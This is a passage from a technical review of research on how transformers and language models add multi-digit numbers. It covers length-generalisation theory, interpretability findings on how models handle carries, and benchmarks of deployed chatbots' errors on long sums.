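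Carrying can also be a problem. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, determine exactly which finite-memory tasks belong to C-RASP. The class does not include the flip-flop, a one-bit memory that some inputs set to 1, others set to 0 and the rest leave unchanged. The carry behaves the same way when one adds from the units column, because each column creates a carry, absorbs any that arrives or passes it on unchanged.

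A C-RASP program therefore cannot track the carry from the operands alone in this order. If the model writes its answer starting with the units digit, it can work out the carry from the column it has just finished and doesn't need the flip-flop.

The theory also gives a reason why index hints help. Kraus and colleagues use an extension of C-RASP with an unlimited supply of markers, which a program can compare without handling each one individually. They prove that the idealised learner can learn to carry out any computation at longer lengths, given these markers and a suitable format for written-out steps. Real models have a limited vocabulary, but their context is also limited, so they need only enough markers for the longest text they can process.

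Without such markers, and with standard position encodings, written-out steps help much less. Kraus and colleagues proved that the guarantee then covers only problems in TC⁰, which highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve. Addition and multiplication both belong to TC⁰, so this result does not rule them out.

### How long the training examples must be

The C-RASP theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, but does not give that length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how to calculate it. Their idealised learner sees every string up to a certain length with the right answer, and chooses the simplest rule that fits them all. They define length complexity as the training length this learner needs to learn every rule up to a given complexity.

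A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of *c* states. A training length of 2*c* − 2 is enough to determine its rule for strings of every length. An automaton needs only three states to check a sum if it reads one column at a time from the units, with both operand digits and the proposed answer digit. The states represent a carry of 0, a carry of 1, and an error already found. With *c* = 3, the bound is 4, so all correct and incorrect sums of up to four columns are enough to determine the rule for checking sums of any length.

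Duan and colleagues trained transformers on sums of up to about six digits, and the models still failed on longer ones. The automaton result suggests that the shortness of the training examples was not the main problem. Short sums are enough to identify the addition rule if the learner receives aligned columns and considers the simplest automata first. A transformer must also learn to align the columns, and it can represent many other rules that fit the same sums.

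For more powerful classes of rules, a useful bound may not exist. Chen and colleagues proved that one can calculate a sufficient training length for a class exactly when one can decide whether two descriptions in it define the same rule. With a known sufficient length, one can in principle decide this by comparing the two rules on every string up to that length, because rules that agree on all of those strings agree everywhere.

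Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, used this connection to prove that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, even for programs of two layers. Their proof translates equations into C-RASP programs:

1. The number of times a letter appears in a string stands for the value of a variable. A program can check *x* + *y* = *z* by comparing counts.
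2. To check *x* × *y* = *z*, the program requires the string to consist of equal blocks. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string has two *x*'s followed by three blocks, each with two *z*'s and one *y* (and some helper letters).
3. By combining such checks, one can write a program that accepts some string exactly when a given system of equations has a solution in whole numbers.
4. No algorithm can decide this for every system, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. So no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program differs from one that rejects everything.

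If a computable bound existed, one could decide this by trying every string up to that length. Each C-RASP task has some sufficient training length, but no general formula can calculate it from the size of the program. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why transformers in experiments generalize only to limited lengths. It is a weak explanation of failures on addition, because the hard programs in the proof encode arbitrary equations, whereas addition has a very small rule.

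The table compares the bounds for different classes. *T* measures the size of the constants in a program, and *K* is the number of attention heads.

| Class of rules | Sufficient training length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with *c* states | 2*c* − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP | Grows at most like *T*² | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | At most *T* to a power proportional to *K* | Chen and colleagues |
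| C-RASP₊ | Exponential in the size of the program | Yang and colleagues |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |

C-RASP₊ is a fragment of C-RASP that can count only up to a fixed threshold. It can express the same tasks as transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed number of bits, including inside attention. Real computers also use a fixed number of bits, so C-RASP₊ is arguably more realistic than full C-RASP.

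The exponential bound for C-RASP₊ cannot be improved in the worst case. For example, a program that accepts only strings of exactly one million *a*'s is short, because the number takes only 20 bits to write. But no training string shorter than a million symbols can distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing.

A learner that needs every string up to an exponential length needs a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduced this number to exponential in the size of the program, for both C-RASP₊ and one-layer C-RASP. They proved that if two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a million *a*'s followed by one *b*", so the learner can skip strings that do not compress well.

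This result helps explain why transformers can fail to generalize to longer strings even on a task that C-RASP can express. Ordinary parity is outside C-RASP, but bounded parity, which limits the number of ones, is inside it. Transformers still fail to extend bounded parity to longer strings, even when the limit is fairly low. A C-RASP₊ program for bounded parity has to list every even number up to the limit, so its size grows in proportion to the limit and the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially. A program that checks whether a string has more than *k* ones only has to include the number *k*, which takes few bits to write. The bound for this task grows only polynomially with *k*, and Zetzsche and colleagues found that transformers extended it almost perfectly. Because these are upper bounds, the experiments fit the explanation but do not prove that bounded parity needs so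 many examples.

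## Inside trained models: which procedure is carried out

Many rules fit the same short sums, and test scores give only indirect evidence of which one a network has learned. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a sum and writing the answer. Even a small network computes thousands of them for each sum, so finding the relevant ones takes care.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known quantity, such as the carry into the tens column, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new sums, the activations contain information about that carry. The network may never use this information, however, so the probe's success is not evidence that the information affects the network's answer.

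Interventions give causal evidence because the researcher changes some activations while the network is running and checks how the answer changes. Ablation typically replaces the activations with their average over many sums, activation patching replaces them with those from a different sum, and steering pushes them in a chosen direction. Precise effects are the most convincing. If patching in a carry changes one digit of the answer as the carry should and leaves the other digits unchanged, the patched activations very probably represent that carry. An answer that merely becomes wrong is weaker evidence, because the change may have damaged almost any part of the calculation.

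Researchers can also guess from a model's errors what it has failed to learn, then test the guess by training. They add examples that should correct the failure and compare the result with a model given the same amount of other data. This gives causal evidence that the content of the examples matters, but it does not show where in the network the procedure is carried out.

### A one-layer adder that looks two columns ahead

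Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model was trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, too few for memorisation to explain its success on new ones. It output the leading digit first, so it could not work from right to left as people do.

Instead, the model calculated each digit of the answer separately, in the step just before writing it. Ablating its activations at positions before the equals sign made no difference, while ablating the heads at any later position mostly affected a single answer digit. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the heads appear to divide the work like this:

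- One head adds the two digits in the column, ignoring carries.
- Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to nine, or does neither.
- The remaining head checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

The rest of the layer would then have to map each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations of results to a digit. The evidence for this description is uneven. On sums without carries, ablating the first of these heads raised the model's average error measure from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08, so the first head clearly does the basic addition. Quirke and Barez acknowledge that they have not proved the 60-case lookup experimentally.

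The description correctly predicted which sums the model would get wrong. In 45 + 55 = 100, the carry passes through one column that adds up to nine, and the model usually got such sums right. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry passes through two such columns, so the leading digit depends on a column three places to its right, which no head checks. The model was unreliable on sums of this kind.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, retrained the one-layer model and found errors in 1.26% of a million sums. If those sums were random, a rule that uses digits up to two columns to the right would fail on 1.35% of them, and one limited to the next column would fail on 17%. The measured rate supports the original description, but the later paper's example of a typical error, 0901 for 555 + 446, is what the one-column rule would give.

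Adding more sums with long carries to the training data made the one-layer model learn faster but did not reduce its final error. Adding attention heads did not help either, but adding a second layer did. This suggests that the model failed on long carries because one layer could not do the necessary computation, not because it had seen too few examples. Quirke and colleagues trained two-layer models on data in which 60% of the problems came from rare, difficult types. For numbers of 5 to 13 digits, these models made at most three errors per million sums.

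The researchers worked out from the models' activations a procedure that processes columns from left to right. Each column gets one of three labels: it will produce a carry, it will not, or it is uncertain because its digits add to nine. An uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds and tens columns are both uncertain, but the units column adds to 13 and produces a carry. Both uncertain columns therefore produce carries too, and the answer starts with 1.

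Activation patching supports this account. Swapping in activations that changed only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digit the account predicts, while swaps that left the carry the same did not change that digit. A five-digit model also kept 94% of its accuracy when all of its 152 components were ablated except the 48 linked to the procedure, but none when 48 random components were kept instead.

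An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 accurate models that could add, although different heads performed them in different models. The detailed patching covered only four models and did not identify a single head that selects the deciding column. The models had enough redundancy that no single component was essential.

### Four failures behind one low score

Shintani used targeted training data to separate several causes of failure in a one-layer model trained on every two-digit sum. The first was layout, because putting an extra zero in front of each number cut the model's accuracy on these sums from 92.0% to 0.08%.

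Shintani tried several ways of representing position, including simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus labels, but none solved the layout problem on its own. When the same 10,000 sums were added to the training data in the longer layout, accuracy on that layout rose to 44.3%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 58.9%. The model still failed every test sum that had true three-digit operands and no carry into the hundreds.

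The next failure was in the hundreds digit. When both operands are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer equals the carry from the tens column, so a model can fit the training data by writing that carry in the hundreds place. For 241 + 320 = 561, which has no carry from the tens, this rule gives 0 instead of 5.

Shintani compared the scores a model gave the carry digit and the correct digit on such sums. The carry digit scored 288 higher on average, and 336 higher after extra training on sums of the familiar kind. After training on examples chosen to correct the mistake, the correct digit scored 110 higher. The model then got the upper two digits of the four-digit answer right in 69% of sums without a carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. It got the whole answer right in only 3%.

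Most of these answers now had correct upper digits and wrong lower ones. Shintani therefore took a model with the hundreds digit already repaired and compared the effects of four kinds of extra training data, in equal amounts. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, accuracy was 31.0% with the control data, 32.6% with training on the upper digits, 39.6% with training on the lower digits, and 54.1% with training on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. The model had apparently needed to learn which lower digits go with which upper ones. The combined data also worked best in a larger, two-layer model.

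One narrow kind of error remained in that larger model. Of the wrong answers with correct upper digits, 95% to 97% were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit was usually too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. The table shows the effect of each repair. Each row uses a different measure, so the two percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Failure | Training data that helped | Measure | Without it | With it |
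|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra zero in front | The same sums in the longer layout | Two-digit sums in that layout | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit copies the carry | Examples that separate the two | Upper two digits right | 0.1% | 68.9% |
| Upper and lower digits do not match | Lower digits with the correct upper ones | Whole answer right | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| Tens digit too low or too high | Examples aimed at this error | Whole answer right, sums of 1,000 or more | 66.4% | 82.2% |

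The controls make this good evidence that each repair worked because of what it taught, rather than because of extra training. In the last comparison, for example, the targeted data did better in nine of ten seeds. But Shintani ran separate experiments with different starting models rather than repairing one model step by step, so the order of the failures is partly inferred from the errors that remained. The final scores also do not measure length generalisation, because each repair taught the model something about the longer sums it would be tested on.

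### Heuristics, circles and digits in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and their procedures are much harder to identify. Many also write numbers of up to three digits as one token. To answer 347 + 231, such a model has to produce 578 in a single step rather than digit by digit.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama-3-8B, on problems with numbers up to about 1,000. Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons (individual units) in each of these layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

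Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron in Llama-3-8B activates in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. For 226 − 68 = 158, it favours 31 candidates. A neuron for results that end in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and others could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rough rules, none of which gives the answer alone. They automatically matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns, and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers.

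The interventions give causal evidence that the neurons produce the answers. However, the tests of which components matter used only problems the models answered correctly, so they do not show whether the same neurons explain the errors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), propose that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. To see how rotation can add, give every number *n* an angle of 36*n* degrees, so that ten steps make a full turn. For 7 + 8, the angles are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is one and a half turns and points in the same direction as 180°, the angle for 5. This is the last digit of 15. A network can combine the angles with the usual formula

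cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

and a similar one for the sine. The circle loses track of how large a number is, and the helix restores this by adding a direction that grows with the number. Circles with other periods can supply further information about the result.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that models calculate the digits separately, even when they write the whole answer as one token. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, then replaced only those neurons' activations with activations from another problem. In their example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and the activations of its units-column neurons are replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons determine only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

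In Llama-3-8B, patches like this produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 69% for hundreds. In the larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 34%. When the answer did change, though, the change was mostly in the intended digit. The groups of neurons were large, and in Llama-3-8B about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied belonged to at least one group. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that the work is divided by column than of how each column is added.

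These accounts may partly describe the same thing. Baeumel and colleagues examined individual neurons within their groups and found heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues reported. For example, the hundreds group included a neuron for results between 900 and 999, and the units group included one for even results. A neuron that responds to every tenth number could also be part of a circular code. Baeumel and colleagues compared only a small selection of neurons with the heuristics and present the comparison as exploratory.

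Baeumel and colleagues also cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who describe two pathways for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its exact last digit. Combining them would require both range detection and digit-by-digit calculation.

### How the carry gets into the next column

Adding each column separately works only when there is no carry, and Baeumel and colleagues' main experiments excluded carries. In an additional test, they patched the units neurons for 347 + 231 with activations from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12. If those neurons also sent the carry to the tens column, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more. The patch changed the units digit but mostly did not pass on the carry, which the model probably computes elsewhere.

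*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found information about carries in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it added three-digit numbers. By layer 19 of 32, trained probes could identify the carries from the units, tens and hundreds columns almost perfectly. All three reached this level at about the same layer, with no sign that the model computes the units before the tens.

Yan describes a sequence in which the model recognises the form of the problem, calculates the carries and the sum, represents the individual digits and selects the answer token. The middle stages are less clearly separated than this suggests, because one probe for the sum had to distinguish only ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, and so needed only the last digit. That probe succeeded by about layer 19, while the probes for individual digits became accurate only after about layer 25. All these results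 come from probes or next-token scores, so they do not show that the model uses the information in this order.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how carrying goes wrong. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token, starting with the leading digit, so at each digit it must estimate the carry from all the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1 into the hundreds column.

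Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this value with some random error and then rounds it down. The best fit to the model's mistakes was a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The predicted chance of a mistake is then extremely small at 1.51, but about 2% when the value is 0.1 from a whole number and about 42% when it is 0.01 away. The observed mistake rate did rise sharply near whole numbers, although the formula left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

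Long carry chains are especially hard for such a procedure because they leave the value very close to a whole number. In 2748 + 5253, the columns below the thousands add up to 1.001 thousands, so a model with an error of 0.05 would do little better than guess whether the thousands column receives a carry.

The same idea may explain why the models in *The Lookahead Limitation* did better than a strict one-column rule on three-digit sums whose tens digits add to nine. With random units digits, an error of 0.05 would give the right leading digit about 68% of the time when a carry arrives from the units and 76% when it does not. Mistral and Gemma scored between 71% and 86%. These figures are similar, but the comparison is rough because the error level comes from a different model and task.

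Probes on Qwen3-4B could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues used the probes to recalculate doubtful digits from the column total and the carry, which raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, accuracy was 96.0% when the true carry replaced the decoded one and 90.5% when the true column total did. Errors in this procedure therefore came mainly from the carry.

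The causal evidence is weaker. Wen and colleagues shifted the model's internal state from one typical of writing 4 towards one typical of writing 5, and the answer changed as expected. States near the boundary needed a smaller shift. But they did this at the last layer, where the direction from a 4 to a 5 could change the output whether or not it represents a carry.

Dalton's experiments are a useful check on such claims because they include attempts to change the carry itself. Dalton used Olmo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes applied at the end of the prompt identified incoming carries about 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. Accuracy barely differed between the first and last stages. Each probe had at most 192 training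 problems, so limited data, as well as the different model, may explain why these probes were less accurate than Yan's.

Dalton then used pairs of problems in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. None of the three interventions controlled the carry reliably:

- Steering in the direction found by the probes had no more effect than steering in random directions.
- A method that learns which part of the activations to swap gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one.
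- Patching the eight tokens before the relevant calculation never gave the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

The carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than these methods changed, or the model may not represent it as a single yes-or-no value. Dalton notes that no earlier study of language models had found activations that changed a digit, updated the carry correctly and left the rest of the answer intact. Quirke and colleagues did trace carries in their small, specialised adders, so the gap in the evidence is specific to language models.

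### What post-training does to written addition

Language models can also write out the column method, which moves some of the procedure into text that researchers can read. Dalton compared three versions of Olmo-3: one trained on example responses, one trained further on preferred responses, and a final one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On sums of two, four and six digits, writing out steps raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%, counting only the sums where it finished its response both with and without steps. The other two versions' accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount, and the difference between the first and final versions' gains was not significant either.

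The steps written by the final version were also more useful to other versions. In one test of 100 sums of two or four digits, the first version got 89% right after reading its own steps and 96% after reading the final version's. The final version got 91% right with the first version's steps and 95% with its own. Post-training thus seems to have improved the steps the model wrote more than its ability to use the steps it read. However, both versions got at least 98% of these sums right without written steps, so the steps were not necessary for problems this short.

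The written steps influenced the answers. Dalton gave both versions complete but incorrect working for ten sums that they could solve directly. The first version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final version did so on seven.

Dalton also blocked attention to parts of the text while the model continued writing. Blocking only the sentence that used a carry did little more harm than blocking a random sentence. When Dalton also blocked the sentence before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, the final version of the model made more errors than it did with a random pair blocked. It could apparently recover the carry from either sentence. Blocking both sentences also disturbed other digits, so the effect was not limited to the carry.

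### Whether the accounts can all be true

Differences between models cannot explain all the disagreement, because several of these studies used versions of Llama-3-8B on numbers of up to three digits. Nikankin and colleagues describe the model's method as unordered heuristics, while Baeumel and colleagues describe it as organised by column. Both descriptions can be right if the heuristics work within columns, but the two groups still disagree about how much structure the method has. A decisive test would have to include carries.

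The format of the answer probably accounts for other differences. A model that writes 578 as one token must compute all three digits at once, whereas a model that writes single digits has to compute only the next digit and the carry into it. Baeumel and colleagues found this contrast. Just before writing the first digit, Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, had a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. Wen and colleagues' estimate of the value of the lower columns also makes most sense for a model that writes single digits, leading digit first.

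| | Models | Problems | Form of answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J | Numbers up to about 1,000 | One token | Patching and ablation |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3 and Olmo 2 | Three digits, mostly without carries | Mostly one token | Patching |
| Yan | Mainly Llama 3 | Mostly three digits | One token | Probes |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three operands of ten digits | One token per digit | Probes, steering at the last layer |
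| Dalton | Olmo-3-7B | Two, four and six digits | Direct or with written steps | Probes, failed carry interventions, changes to the written steps |

The trigonometric and heuristic accounts also overlap. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features matter for addition but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism. Wen and colleagues argue against a plain circle, on which 9 and 0 would be neighbours. In Qwen3-4B, the states for writing 9 and 0 were far apart, which fits a helix better.

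### Finding a procedure does not show how far it extends

Most of the experiments on language models used three-digit numbers, and none tested whether a procedure found at one length also explained the model's answers at much greater lengths. Finding heuristics for results between 150 and 180 reveals little about how a model computes 30-digit sums, which it has to write in several tokens. Wen and colleagues used ten-digit operands, which are long enough for carry chains to matter, but their main results concern a single length.

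The same question remains open for the small adders. Quirke and colleagues trained a separate model for each length and reported no tests on longer sums. Their left-to-right procedure is correct for numbers of any size, but a network may implement it only at the positions it has learned. In one six-digit model, the attention heads checked the columns in a partly jumbled order, so there was no regular sequence to extend to a seventh column.

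*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) adopts Quirke and Barez's description of parallel addition, but its own models with absolute position encodings did drastically worse on six digits than on five.

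## How deployed language models do on longer sums

A chatbot asked to add two long numbers gets none of the aids that helped small transformers add numbers of 100 digits or more. The digits come in reading order, without column labels or padding, and the model normally writes the leading digit of its answer first. Most of the detailed tests of this case used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have beaten many of the scores, so the kinds of mistakes these tests found are of more lasting interest than the scores.

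### One hundred sums at every length

For *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google drew 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a pair the same length. They gave each model all 10,000 sums, one per prompt, and told it to write just the answer. Other wordings did not clearly improve accuracy.

Bie and colleagues graded leniently. They removed commas and accepted a reply if any string of digits in it matched the sum exactly, so a reply with the right answer followed by a wrong one still passed.

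One study tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

### Misaligned operands and close carries

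Most of the wrong answers were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. The right answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the second number one place to the right is in effect adding 5555550 and 123456, so its answer starts with 567900. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about one time in 50,000.

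The other common error occurs at a close carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. In 2748 + 5253 = 8001, the hundreds column adds up to 10, so an answer that starts with 7 has missed a close carry. Bie and colleagues looked only at the first wrong digit from the left, and counted it as this kind of error if it was one too low and immediately left of a column that adds up to 10, or one too high and immediately left of a column that adds up to 9. A random wrong digit would meet these conditions only about 2% of the time, so errors that meet them are good evidence of a specific weakness.

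| Model | Digits per token | Wrong answers of either type | Most common shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Mixed, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignment errors. Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers fitted only the close carry description, 8,081 fitted only the misalignment description, and 543 fitted both. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and occasionally thousands of digits long.

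Of the two main errors, a close carry error usually leaves most of the answer's digits correct, whereas a misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong. Scoring each digit separately would therefore hide most close carry errors and exaggerate misalignments.

The limited lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues describe and the rounding errors that Wen and colleagues propose would also cause mistakes on close carries. The value the model has to round down lies between 1.0 and 1.1 if the next column adds up to 10, and between 0.9 and 1.0 if it adds up to 9. In either case, a small error can push the estimate across 1 and change the carry.

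### Why GPT-5 does better at multiples of three

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three. Its tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, and any one or two digits left over form a shorter token at the end. For example, 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.

When the number of digits is a multiple of three, every token is full and represents a thousand times the value the same digits would have one token later. A leftover digit breaks this pattern. For example, 1234567 is split into 123, 456 and 7, so the 456 stands for 4,560. The model must account for the length of the last token to calculate the value of any earlier one. Bie and colleagues connect the pattern to misalignment, which was GPT-5's most common error.

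Operand lengths divisible by three do not remove the problem entirely. About 60% of the long sums in this test have one more digit than their operands, so the answer splits at different places from the operands.

Misalignment errors also followed a cycle of three in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit per token. The most common shifts also suggest a link to tokenization, since they were three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for Gemini and Gemma, or one token in each case. Anthropic does not describe its tokenizer in detail, so Bie and colleagues inferred how it groups digits from the company's token-counting tool.

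Models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so such tokens are not an obvious remedy. Longer tokens may give a model fewer items to line up, though mixed lengths may undo part of the benefit. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about tokenizers. Bie and colleagues cite a more direct experiment by Singh and Strouse in 2024, in which GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced its tokenizer to group digits from the right, as commas do in ordinary writing.

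*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) gives each number a single token made from its binary floating-point form. Small language models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. But the encoding has a fixed number of bits and the tests stopped at 15 significant digits, so the method avoids the problem of long numbers without solving it.

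### Independent errors or an accuracy cliff

Bie and colleagues assume that a model has the same chance, *p*, of making a mistake at each of a sum's *n* close carries, regardless of what happened at the earlier ones. The chance of it making no such mistakes is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.02, this is about 67% for a sum with 20 close carries and 45% for one with 40.

They tested whether mistakes at close carries are independent, using sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. If they are independent, the chance of handling exactly *i* close carries correctly before the first mistake should be *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. They set *p* to match each model's error rate and compared the formula's predictions with where the first mistake occurred. The match was often close, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry,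 so independence is only an approximation for them.

Wanda Hou, Leon Zhou and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). They gave language models three repetitive tasks with tools switched off: adding two *N*-digit numbers, replacing each letter of a string with the next one in a small alphabet, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that combine by a fixed table. They usually put ten new problems in each prompt and tested most lengths on about 100 problems in all.

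If every step has the same independent chance of error, accuracy falls exponentially with length. Wanda Hou and colleagues measured 19 accuracy curves, four of them for addition, and rejected this pattern on every one. Accuracy stayed high for longer than an exponential curve allows and then fell faster, a collapse that they call an accuracy cliff. They describe it with the formula

accuracy = exp(−*β*₀ *N* *α*^(*N* − 1))

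where *β*₀ is the basic error rate per step and *α* measures how much that rate grows with each extra digit. Setting *α* to 1 gives independent errors, and the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10.

Even a value of *α* close to 1 makes a large difference over many digits. Suppose a model gets half of its 200-digit sums right. With independent errors, it would get 71% right at 100 digits and 25% at 400. With *α* = 1.005, those figures would be 81% and 2%. Three other formulas with a similar bend fitted the data about as well, so the evidence supports an accelerating decline, but its exact shape is uncertain.

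The table gives the length at which each model got half of its sums right. The last column shows how much the results varied from prompt to prompt, relative to the variation expected from chance alone.

| Model | Half of sums right at | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 digits | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 digits | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 digits | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | 73 digits | 2.1 |

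Counting digits instead of close carries cannot explain the disagreement. Close carries make up about 19% of the columns in random sums of any length. If the error rate per close carry, *p*, were constant, accuracy on random *N*-digit sums would be about (1 − 0.19*p*)^*N*, which also falls exponentially with *N*.

Putting ten sums in one prompt might explain part of the collapse in accuracy. The reply is about ten times as long, and the model's earlier mistakes remain in its context as it continues. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that in long tasks a language model is more likely to make mistakes after it has already made some, unless it reasons before each reply. Within a single sum, this effect cannot lower the exact-match score, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. It could lower the score across the ten sums, but they would then tend to succeed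 or fail together. Claude Sonnet 4's sums showed no such tendency, and its accuracy still collapsed faster than independent errors allow. The length of the reply might matter in some other way.

The two groups also counted different errors. Wanda Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, so their curves include errors from misaligned operands. Bie and colleagues excluded answers with those errors when they tested their formula. If misalignment becomes more likely as numbers get longer, whole-answer accuracy will fall faster than the formula predicts, even when carry errors are independent.

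Bie and colleagues tested independence at only one number of close carries. They found that mistakes are spread fairly evenly within answers of about one size, but *p* could still rise with length. If *p* were 0.005 at 50 digits, 0.02 at 100 and 0.05 at 200, the mistakes at each length would look independent, yet accuracy would fall from 95% to 68% and then to 14%. In Wen and colleagues' account, this would happen if the random error in the estimated carry grew with the length of the number.

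An experiment could test whether the cliff comes mainly from the prompt format or from addition itself by putting one sum in each prompt, excluding misaligned answers and estimating *p* separately at several lengths. Repeating it with ten sums per prompt would show how much the format contributes. If *p* stayed constant across lengths with one sum per prompt but rose with length with ten, the cliff would be due more to the format than to addition.

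Wanda Hou and colleagues also offer a theory based on the physics of disordered magnets, in which errors at different positions influence each other. It produces a sharp drop in accuracy only because they assume that these influences keep their strength as the answer gets longer, and they present it as a description rather than a mechanism. They suggest splitting long problems. When they divided the Pauli task into two parts, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the problems right rose from about 80 to 136. They did not try this on addition, where each part would have to pass its carry to the next.

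### What reasoning effort and code execution change

Extra reasoning makes little difference on sums of moderate length. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models did very well on addition and subtraction whether or not they reasoned at length.

Multiplication and division were much harder. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 60% on either. The score is roughly the share of digits, counting from the left, that come before the first error. Longer reasoning raised the scores considerably but took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not verify that the commercial ones complied, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

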